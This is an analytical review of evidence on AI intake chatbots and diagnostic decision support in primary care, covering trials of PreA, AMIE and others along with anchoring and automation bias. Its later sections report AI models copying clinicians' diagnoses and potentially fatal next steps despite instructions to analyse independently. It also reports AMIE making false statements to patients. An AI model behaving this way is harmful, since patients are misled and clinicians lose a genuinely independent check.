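At Cedars-Sinai, the physicians could open the AI's recommendations, but Zeltzer and colleagues don't know how often they did. A clinic can avoid this gap by logging when someone opens a report and how long it stays open. Without that log, the clinic can't tell whether a bad decision came from following the AI's advice or from never having seen it.

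Some reports go unread, which is another reason for the AI to alert a nurse during the interview about the 52-year-old's swollen calf. If the swelling is recorded only in the report, staff may not find out in time.

### How much time the report saves

The Chinese trial has the best evidence on time because it compared randomly assigned groups. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for the control group, a difference of 76 seconds. But the specialists also had to read PreA's reports, which took longer than reading a patient's age and sex.

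| Minutes per patient | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| **Specialist's total** | **3.39** | **4.48** |
| Patient answers PreA's questions | 3.51 | 0 |
| **Patient's total** | **6.65** | **4.41** |

The specialist saves a net 1.1 minutes or so per patient, or 24%. The patient spends 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, a little over three minutes for each minute the specialist saves. That was a good trade at these hospitals, where patients waited about half an hour anyway. It would be less worthwhile for a patient who has to answer the questions at home after work, although she may still prefer having time to think.

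Patients who had help from an assistant did not have significantly shorter consultations than those who used PreA alone. This matters for the cost of a service, because a clinic that needs a member of staff beside every patient may lose more time than it saves. Consultations were shorter with PreA in every patient group studied, including those with little schooling or low incomes.

Tao and colleagues also report that specialists who took part in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, 15% more than the 24.8 seen by similar specialists who did not. This comparison is weaker than the one on consultation length because the researchers did not assign specialists to the trial at random. Instead, they matched 80 pairs by characteristics such as specialty, shift and seniority. Doctors who volunteer for a study of efficiency may already work faster than their colleagues.

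An increase of this size is just about plausible. The trial had about 12 PreA patients for each specialist. If a specialist saw all 12 in one shift, PreA would save nearly 14 minutes net, enough for three or four more consultations, which is close to the reported difference. If those patients were spread over several days, PreA would save too little time per shift to explain the increase.

Other clinics probably won't save 24% of their clinicians' time, because these consultations were very short and the control group's specialists started with almost nothing on paper. The 1.1 minutes saved would be only about 6% of a 15- to 20-minute visit. The saving could be larger where doctors take longer histories, or disappear where a nurse already writes a good summary.

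It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from the report. A patient who has just answered nine or ten questions about her illness has rehearsed her story and may tell it more briefly. Clinicians in Boston noticed that patients arrived with their thoughts organized. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) describes patients who received plain-language AI summaries written for them before seeing a neurosurgeon and reported better interactions. A clinic could separate the effect of the report from that of the interview by interviewing every patient and sending the clinician the report for a random half, while passing on alerts for all of them.

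The shorter consultations did not make the Chinese patients feel rushed. On a five-point scale, those who had used PreA alone rated the ease of communication at 3.99, compared with 3.44 in the control group, and the specialist's attentiveness at 3.87, compared with 3.36. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. The gain in attentiveness was not significant for high-income patients or in paediatrics.

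### Whether the report changes what clinicians decide

In Boston, clinicians thought the AMIE chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25 of the 44 visits (57%) for which they had read the report. They thought it had not in eight visits, and in the other 11 they could not decide or left the question blank. These answers don't show what changed or whether the patient benefited. It would count as a change if a clinician asked about blood clots in the family because AMIE had not, or if she skipped the leg examination because chest infection was at the top of AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

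Clinicians found the preparation helpful in 33 of the 44 visits, somewhat unhelpful in four, and somewhat harmful in one. But clinicians seldom notice when they are anchoring, so surveys are a poor way to detect it.

Tao and colleagues used the specialists' notes to check whether they had simply adopted PreA's suggestions. If they had, notes about PreA patients should differ from notes about other patients. The researchers took 576 notes from the two PreA groups and 300 from the control group, trained a program on two thirds of them to recognise which came from PreA patients, and tested it on the rest.

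The program failed. The researchers measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines two figures: the share of the notes it labelled "PreA" that really were, and the share of all PreA notes that it found. The score was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 66% of the notes came from PreA patients, so a program that labelled notes by tossing a coin would be right about 66% of those it called "PreA" and would find half of them all. Its F1 score would be

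$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.66 \times 0.50}{0.66 + 0.50} \approx 0.57$$

The trained program therefore did no better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences between the groups in the wording of the histories and examinations, or in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each note.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying, because the program would probably have detected it if specialists had pasted in PreA's text or ordered every test it suggested. But the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. Copying is much easier in a service that places the AI's text beside an empty note in the electronic record, so the Chinese result is weak evidence that clinicians wouldn't copy there.

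The test is much weaker as evidence against anchoring. Suppose that 100 breathless patients in each group include five with a clot in the lung. Specialists without PreA find all five. Specialists with PreA find three and send the other two patients home with a clot, because PreA listed chest infection first and they looked no further. The other 98 diagnoses are the same as they would have been without PreA, and the two wrong notes look like any other note about a chest infection. Neither the program nor a count of diagnoses could distinguish the groups.

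To detect anchoring, researchers need to know what the AI suggested for each patient and what the doctor would have decided without seeing the suggestion. They could let PreA interview every patient but hide its report, with its list of suggested diagnoses, from half of the specialists. If specialists agreed with the first diagnosis on the list in 90% of cases when they saw it and 75% when they did not, the list would have changed 15% of the diagnoses. The researchers could then check whether the AI had been right in those cases.

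Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes, but only for patients whose specialist had seen the report. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had written no diagnosis. When the specialist had written one, it agreed with PreA's at least 92% of the time. This could mean that PreA was nearly always right, that specialists followed it even when it was wrong, or that the comparison was lenient, since a match with any accepted diagnosis on PreA's list counted as agreement. The blank notes also gave the program less text in which to find a difference.

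The specialists' own opinions are some evidence that the suggestions influenced them. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 said that PreA was useful in their decision-making. Of these, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, and 56 named its help in taking and recording the history. They may have valued the suggestions only for confirming their opinion or for helping them decide faster, without changing the decision. But if the suggestions sometimes improve a diagnosis, they can also sometimes make it worse.

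### How good the suggestions were

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 Boston cases, among the top three in 73 and at the top in 55. With so few patients, the true rate could differ by chance alone, from about 84% to 96% for the whole list and from about 46% to 66% for the top position. The count also includes suggestions that two physicians judged very close to the final diagnosis but not exact.

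These figures combine results from two models, because Brodeur and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations. They expected Flash to be only slightly worse, but a study with about 50 patients per model is too small to test this reliably. If Flash missed the right diagnosis in 15% of cases and Pro in 5%, a study of that size would probably find no significant difference. A clinic whose supplier changes models would need to check several hundred cases to notice such a drop.

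A bigger problem is that AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians read each patient's chart and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis. They did not see AMIE's output, but the clinicians who had written the charts had been sent its list of diagnoses. If a clinician reads "viral bronchitis" at the top of the list, agrees and writes it in the chart, the panel will probably accept it and AMIE will get credit for a correct diagnosis. Most people with a cough recover, so the patient's recovery would not show whether the diagnosis was wrong.

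This could have affected any of the 52 cases, out of 98, in which no test confirmed the final diagnosis. In the other 46, a scan, culture, blood test or similar evidence supported it. AMIE's accuracy was high in those 46 cases and somewhat higher in the 52, but the difference was not statistically significant. Circular reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would the tested cases being harder, because doctors tend to order tests when the diagnosis isn't obvious. Testing also doesn't completely remove the AI's influence, since its list may affect which tests the clinician orders.

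The researchers could get some idea of the effect by looking separately at the 16 visits for which the clinician had not read the report. If AMIE's list matched the chart just as often in those visits, circularity would be a smaller worry, although 16 cases are too few to settle the question. In a larger study, researchers could withhold the list from some clinicians, which would also let them measure anchoring.

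Tao and colleagues had expert physicians rate PreA's reports and specialists' notes without knowing which was which. For diagnosis, the reports scored 4.49 out of 5 and the notes 2.49. The difference mostly reflects how little busy specialists write down. The comparison included blank notes, and a specialist who writes nothing may still have made the right diagnosis.

Before the trial, the same team compared two versions of PreA on 300 simulated patients. They had developed one with patients, nurses, doctors and community health workers, and had trained the other further on transcripts of 515 real primary care consultations. The additional training made PreA considerably worse. Its diagnoses scored 2.47 out of 5 instead of 4.67, it gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, and it failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%. It also picked up the doctors' unfriendly tone. If a supplier offers to train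 its model on a clinic's own conversations, the clinic should first consider whether it wants the model to imitate them.

### When the AI and the clinician disagree

The Boston reviewers preferred the clinicians' plans for practicality and cost but found no significant difference in the plans' appropriateness or safety, or in the quality of the diagnoses. Eight physicians reviewed the answers, three for each case. To hide which answers were AMIE's, Brodeur and colleagues cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one and had a language model rewrite all the plans in the same format.

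The disguise only partly worked. The reviewers guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. Reviewers who recognised the AI's plan may have judged it more harshly or more kindly, and the study can't show which happened.

The clinicians also had more information than AMIE, which had only the chat. They could examine the patient and read her records, and many had read AMIE's report. This makes it impressive that AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as theirs. It may also explain why AMIE's plans were less practical, since someone who can't examine the patient has to consider more possibilities and order more tests. But because many of the clinicians had read AMIE's report, the study can't show how well they would have done without it, or whether it made them better or worse.

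The Cedars-Sinai study has the same gap, which affects its main result. The AI's first recommendations agreed with the physician's final ones in 262 of the 461 visits (57%). Other physicians rated the AI's advice optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physician's in 67%. They judged the two equally good in 68% of visits, the AI's better in 21%, and the physician's better in 11%. They found potentially harmful advice from the AI in 2.8% of visits and from the treating physician in 4.6%.

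Zeltzer and colleagues don't know which treating physicians opened the AI's advice, so they can't tell which of two explanations applies. If the physicians read the advice and rejected it, these figures would support the argument of Emanuel and his co-authors that humans who correct a good AI tend to make the results worse. If they didn't open it, the study shows only that the software and the physicians made different mistakes, and that advice doesn't help when nobody reads it. A clinic would want to make overruling the AI harder in the first case and make its advice more visible in the second.

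Other features of the study probably favoured the AI. The raters knew which recommendations came from it. The study excluded visits with incomplete records and visits in which the software's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything. The complaints were common and had clear guidelines, so software that follows rules should do well on them.

Zeltzer's examples are perhaps more useful to a clinic than the averages. The AI was better at noticing warning signs, such as eye pain in someone who wears contact lenses, which can mean a serious infection. It also avoided antibiotics for viral illnesses more consistently. Physicians were better at adjusting to what they learned during the visit. When a patient with COVID-19 reported shortness of breath, a physician might recognise ordinary congestion, while the AI would send the patient to an emergency department.

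These strengths suggest a sensible way to handle disagreement. If the AI's report includes a red flag that the physician's plan does not address, the physician should have to respond to it before closing the visit. If the physician disagrees because of something the patient said or an examination finding, a short note of the reason is enough. For example, a woman's breathlessness and swollen calf should count as an unaddressed red flag until someone has examined her leg.

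### What "no safety stops" means

The supervisors in Boston did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but 100 is too few to show that dangerous conversations are rare. After The Lancet published the study in October 2026, news outlets presented it under headlines such as Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

If the true rate of conversations that need stopping is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

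| True rate | Chance of no stops in 100 conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 2 in 100 | 13% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |

The true rate of stops could be as high as about 3% by the usual statistical standard, which rules out rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. In a clinic with 10,000 AI interviews a year, that would be up to 300 conversations that a supervisor would have stopped. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

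Stopping a chat was also a last resort. Supervisors could instead let it continue and correct it, which they did in three cases, according to the study's preprint. Two were the exchanges about emergency symptoms, and in the third AMIE had told a patient that an operation was in the future when it had already happened.

The Lancet version has a higher count. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, describes the additions as frequent but gives no number. Six in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. At 6%, a clinic doing 200 AI interviews a week would have about 12 in which a watching physician would have felt the need to speak up.

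Most services will not have a physician watching, so these corrections would happen later or not at all. Even with live supervision, a correction made aloud on a video call won't appear in the written transcript that the next clinician receives unless somebody adds it. The supervisor might ask the woman with the swollen calf about her legs, hear about the swelling and tell her to mention it at her visit, but the AI report would still leave it out.

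The conditions in Boston were also safer than those in an ordinary service. The study had screened out riskier patients, and the rest knew a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from arguing with AMIE or testing it with things they had read online. The study gives good reason to run a larger supervised trial, but it doesn't show that a clinic can remove the supervisor.

### Whether patients are better off

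Patients in Boston answered a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after seeing the clinician. Their attitudes became significantly more positive after the chat and remained so after the visit. The study had no control group, so it can't show that relationships between patients and physicians were any better than after an ordinary visit, although Google employee Schaekermann (2026) announced the Lancet paper under a headline about improving them.

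The change in attitude may have other explanations. The patients had volunteered, and about a quarter had already used a chatbot for their own health. They filled in the second questionnaire after a physician had answered their questions and corrected AMIE's mistakes, so the physician may explain part of the change. Fewer than half felt that the system would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of concerns more highly than the patients did.

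None of the three studies measured whether patients got healthier. The best evidence on that comes from Kenya, where the AI is used differently. At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, AI Consult checks the clinician's notes for possible mistakes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to look at the red ones. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

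At first, Penda clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in more than a third of visits. The figure fell to about a fifth after the company coached its staff and tracked how they used the tool. A clinic that emails an AI report without this coaching and tracking is unlikely to get the same effect.

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) reports on newer research into whether Penda's patients benefited. The evidence so far is disappointing. AI support did not reduce treatment failure in the randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cites. One possible reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the diagnosis is wrong, which makes a benefit to the few who don't hard to detect. If treatment fails in 4% of patients and an AI prevents one in ten of those failures, a trial would need roughly 36,000 patients in each group to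 have a good chance of detecting the difference.

AI intake would probably face the same difficulty, because it may most help the rare patient with a clot among hundreds with a cold. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger test that Google is now working on. Randomisation would supply the control group that the Boston study lacked. To measure anchoring as well, the researchers would have to hide the AI's list from some of the clinicians whose patients it has interviewed. They could learn more from fewer people by concentrating on complaints for which a missed diagnosis matters most, such as new breathlessness or chest pain.

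## When the clinician should see the AI's diagnoses

If the AI's report arrives before the visit, the clinician sees its diagnoses before thinking of any. If the 52-year-old's report lists chest infection first, her doctor may ask about phlegm, listen to her chest and hear a faint crackle, and each step makes chest infection seem more likely. A doctor without the report might also have thought of chest infection first, since it is common, and a clinic can't do much about that. It can, however, decide when the doctor sees the AI's list.

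### Anchoring, automation bias and reasonable trust

Anchoring means staying too close to one's own first idea, which doctors did long before they had software. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when the clinician's own knowledge or the evidence should lead them to reject it.

Automation bias and anchoring often occur together, but they can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the doctor finds the swollen calf and suspects a clot, then opens the report, sees chest infection at the top and drops the idea of a scan. That is automation bias, whereas a doctor who had anchored on the clot would have ordered the scan. If the doctor reads the list first and never looks at the patient's legs, that is anchoring on the AI's diagnosis.

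It can also be reasonable to follow the AI, for example when a doctor knows that it is better at diagnosing rashes and has found nothing that contradicts its answer. Some answers accepted this way will still be wrong, so a single bad outcome doesn't prove automation bias.

Researchers can test for anchoring by changing the order in which doctors see the same information. They can test for automation bias by giving doctors wrong advice and counting how often they abandon a correct answer. Tao and colleagues' comparison of specialists' notes used neither test, so most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulations.

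### Whether the AI or the clinician should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's diagnoses before and after they gave their own. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could see the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis and revised. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI disagreed.

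The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the clinician-first group 82%, up from 75% before consulting the AI. The scores cover a physician's whole reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so they are not the percentage of diagnoses that were right.

The two workflows did not differ significantly overall. AI-first scored an estimated 3 points higher, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for clinician-first to a 7.6-point advantage for AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. This was one of several secondary comparisons and needs repeating, but it is evidence against assuming that clinicians always do best by committing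 to an answer before seeing the AI's.

The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score. Staying close to advice this good usually helps, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

Giving physicians access to an AI may not be enough to improve their diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as that trial, and credit their better result to the structured collaboration. Their physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

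Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also randomised the order, with 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Once both groups had seen the AI's suggestions, their accuracy was about the same. But when the AI's suggestion came first and a language model explained it, the share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. The researchers classed physicians as deferential if they gave right answers only on images that the AI had also got right.

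That is a crude measure, because each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. Without AI, the physicians put the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so many of them would have misdiagnosed those images anyway. This also weakens the study's finding that wrong advice barely reduced physicians' accuracy, since their accuracy was already low. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability to catch the AI's errors depends on thinking for themselves first, but the data support this less firmly than the article suggests.

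Some evidence also favours showing the list early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. Anchoring could explain this too, because a doctor who has settled on asthma may dismiss a list that includes a clot. Everett's physicians were more flexible. Fourteen of the clinician-first group never discussed a case with the AI beyond the required steps, yet all 14 changed their answers in some way after reading its analysis.

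### When the AI copies the clinician

A second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first. In the clinician-first group, the AI was told to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it had already been given those answers. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see whether it had followed the instruction. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the clinician-first cases. When the AI went first, its list contained all three diagnoses from a clinician-first physician on the same case only 3% of the time. The sample covered just two of the six written cases, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

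An AI that sees the reasoning of a physician who has missed a clot may leave the clot off its own list, and the physician may then feel more certain. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how much AI copies clinicians, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When they added a clinician's reasoning that lacked the right diagnosis, the share of AI lists containing that diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning from an expert who had included the right diagnosis raised the share by 20.4 points, although some of that gain came from copying.

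GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's proposed next steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. The researchers tried telling three newer models explicitly that the clinician was unsure, and all three regained accuracy they had lost to misleading input.

An intake service can avoid the problem more simply, because the AI finishes its interview before the clinician writes anything. The clinic can save the AI's list of diagnoses at that point and show it later, unrevised. Everett's clinician-first group did not have this protection, so an intake service that hides a saved list might do better than that group's 82%. If the AI updates its list after reading the clinician's notes, the screen should show both versions.

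### How much harm wrong advice does

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that measured how erroneous AI advice affected 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

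Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a loss of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted loss of 18 points. These averages include three cases in which the flawed-advice group received correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss in reasoning scores on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

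Automation bias explains only part of this difference, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case and some of its advantage came from that help. A third group with no AI would have shown how many right answers the physicians gave up. All the physicians in the trial were trained, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't fully protect them.

A follow-up trial tested whether an on-screen warning could reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that were wrong in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw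 this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

A clinic could copy the traffic light fairly cheaply, but it may work less well outside the trial. Other models can probably spot a researcher's planted error more easily than a mistake they tend to make themselves. They would also read the same faulty history, so if the summary for the 52-year-old says "no leg swelling", all three models may give chest infection a green light.

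In the simulation closest to an ordinary visit, the AI listened to the conversation. For *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors each talk to 20 difficult patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see a changing list of diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, after adjustment.

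When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations when they could see it and 38.8% when the software recorded it without showing them. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points. Because doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion, a clinic that counts every shared mistake as automation bias will overestimate the problem.

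Most of the benefit came from the hardest quarter of cases, in which the AI raised accuracy by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy was 8 points lower with the AI. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked difficulty by how unaided doctors had done in the same study. A case on which a few unaided doctors were unlucky would count as hard, and the AI's benefit on it would look larger than it was. The comparison also favoured the AI because doctors without it could not look anything up. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, as an author affiliation.

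### Gains and losses in 100 cases

Average accuracy does not show how often AI advice helps and how often it harms. For example, in 100 hypothetical cases, the clinician alone might be right in 75 and the AI in 85.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone right | 67 | 8 | 75 |
| Clinician alone wrong | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| **Total** | **85** | **15** | **100** |

If both are right, assume that the clinician keeps the right answer, and if both are wrong, that neither rescues the other. That leaves 26 cases in which the advice can make a difference. Suppose the clinician accepts the AI's correct advice in 12 of the 18 cases they would have got wrong, and is misled in 4 of the 8 that only they had right. The number of correct diagnoses is then

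$$75 + 12 - 4 = 83$$

The clinician is right more often with the AI than without it, but would have been right even more often, 85 times, by accepting every suggestion. This is why Emanuel and his co-authors claim that human correction can make a good AI's diagnoses less accurate.

A service needs to measure two rates. The correction rate is the share of their own mistakes that clinicians fix when the AI is right, here 12 of 18 (67%). The retention rate is the share of their own right answers that clinicians keep when the AI is wrong, here 4 of 8 (50%).

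Two services with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often their clinicians accept correct advice and how often they are misled. If clinicians at a second clinic accept correct advice in only 9 of the 18 cases but are misled in only 1 of the 8, they also get 83 right. They benefit less from the AI than clinicians at the first clinic but keep more of their own correct diagnoses. The second clinic is safer if most of the dangerous cases are ones that only clinicians get right, for example because the diagnosis depends on examining a leg.

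To calculate the rates, the clinic needs to know the clinician's diagnosis before seeing the list, the AI's suggestions, the clinician's final diagnosis and what the patient turned out to have. If the clinician reads the list before the visit, there is no earlier diagnosis to record. The clinic can then hide the list in a random half of visits and compare the clinician's accuracy with and without it, separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. In the example, seeing the list raises the clinician's correct diagnoses from 67 to 79 of the 85 cases the AI gets right, and lowers them from 8 to 4 of the 15 it gets wrong.

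Estimating the retention rate to within 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 cases in which only the clinician was right at first. At 8 such cases per 100 visits, that means about 1,200 visits in which the clinician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and the clinic later confirms the correct diagnosis. Small clinics would have to pool their data.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured correction and retention rates among 46 dermatology physicians, who answered 736 multiple-choice questions first alone and then with an AI that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Their correction rate was 64.3%. Their retention rate was 64.6%, which means that when they were right and the AI wrongly disagreed, they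 switched to a wrong answer about a third of the time.

### Whether explanations help

Showing clinicians the reasons for each diagnosis can help them judge it for themselves, but it can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. When Chanda's physicians thought that at least one citation supported the AI's answer, their correction rate was 77%, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the AI was wrong, they kept only 8 of 23 right answers if a citation seemed to support it, compared with 23 of 25 if its citations seemed unsupportive.

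The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so wrong answers with apparently supportive sources may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, a citation that seems to fit an answer is not enough to make the answer safe. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

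Xu and colleagues compared four formats. Physicians saw the AI's prediction with its confidence, a map of the important parts of the image, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The written explanation improved accuracy least and the plain prediction most, but the 8-point gap between them could be due to chance. With written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. That could help a clinic, since a doctor who knows when they might be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test.

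*DiagLink* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test of a system that shows its evidence and reasoning along with each diagnosis. Physicians trusted its correct diagnoses more than its incorrect ones, and the researchers saw no noticeable anchoring. But the test had only 12 scenarios, so one more mistake would have changed accuracy by 8 points. It is far too small to rule out the kind of loss that physicians in Pakistan suffered.

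Evidence against a diagnosis may be more useful than evidence for it. "Cough and contact with a cold" makes a chest infection sound plausible, but the doctor learns what to check from "no fever, no phlegm, and nobody has examined her legs". However, if the AI has wrongly recorded that her calf isn't swollen, it will list "no leg swelling" as evidence against embolism, and its explanation will make the mistake look well founded.

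### Four formats and what they cost in time

The table compares four ways to present the same AI report. The times are rough estimates of how much longer each format takes than reading the history alone, assuming 240 words per minute. The upper estimate for the first row comes from Everett and colleagues, whose clinician-first group took 57 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group, or 92 seconds longer when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, and physicians in the study had to write much more than a visit would require.

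| Format | Main advantage | Main risk | Added time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| History first; diagnoses hidden until the clinician commits | Preserves and records the clinician's own idea | A hurried clinician types anything to open the list | 30–90 seconds |
| Diagnoses with evidence for and against | Helps the clinician check each suggestion | Good-sounding reasons make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive | About 40 seconds for 150 words |
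| Dangerous alternatives listed separately | Draws attention to what the clinician must rule out | Clinicians stop reading a box that appears for everyone | About 10 seconds to read, up to a minute to check |
| No diagnoses | The clinician can't anchor on the AI's list | The clinician loses its correct suggestions | None |

Each day, a clinician who sees 20 patients would spend 10 to 30 minutes on the first format, or about 13 minutes on the second. The 13-minute estimate applies if the clinician reads everything, which the specialists in the Chinese referral trial probably didn't.

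Leaving out the diagnoses takes no extra time. In the invented example, it avoids the 4 losses but also gives up the 12 corrections. It makes sense if the AI is no better than the clinic's own staff, or if the clinic has not yet tested it. It is harder to justify when clinicians work outside their specialty and are more likely to need the suggestions.

A separate list of dangerous alternatives could be very short. For the 52-year-old, it might read, "This history does not rule out pulmonary embolism. Ask about swelling or pain in one leg, and examine both." This gives the doctor less to anchor on than a ranking does, because it doesn't present embolism as likely, and it still works if the AI has misunderstood her answer about her ankles. None of these trials tested such a list on its own. The clinic would have to limit it to one or two conditions that the clinician can check for during the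 visit, or people would soon start skipping it.

German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically described working out their own ideas first and then using a language model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer about a third of the time. Answering first gives clinicians their own diagnosis to compare with the AI's list, but they still have to defend it when the AI disagrees.

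For new breathlessness, chest pain and other complaints in which a missed diagnosis could be fatal, a combination is probably best. The clinician sees the history, any red flags and the dangerous alternatives before the visit. After talking to the patient, the clinician types one to three possible diagnoses, which opens the AI's ranked list. This should happen while the patient is still in the room and before the clinician chooses tests, because a suggestion is much less useful once the patient has gone home. Entering diagnoses first also gives the clinic the "before" answer it needs to calculate the two rates.

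The average results don't prove that delaying the list is more accurate than showing it from the start, and Everett's result for next steps suggests the opposite. The argument for delay is that an intake AI has only the patient's answers, while Everett's AI also had examination findings and test results. A clinician who reads the intake AI's list first may never collect the finding that would prove it wrong. Delay is harder to justify for an uncomplicated urinary infection, so the clinic could show the list immediately.

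Whichever format the clinic chooses, it should never hold back an emergency alert to protect the clinician's independence.

### Loss of skill, and trainees who receive a finished history

A clinician who is always given the AI's history and list of diagnoses may become worse at producing them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

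Patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods, and Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs confirmation. Finding a growth on a screen is also a different skill from taking a history. The evidence that AI helps in colonoscopy is stronger, because a randomised trial found that it raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Losing skill does most harm when the software is unavailable or when the AI misses something the doctor used to catch.

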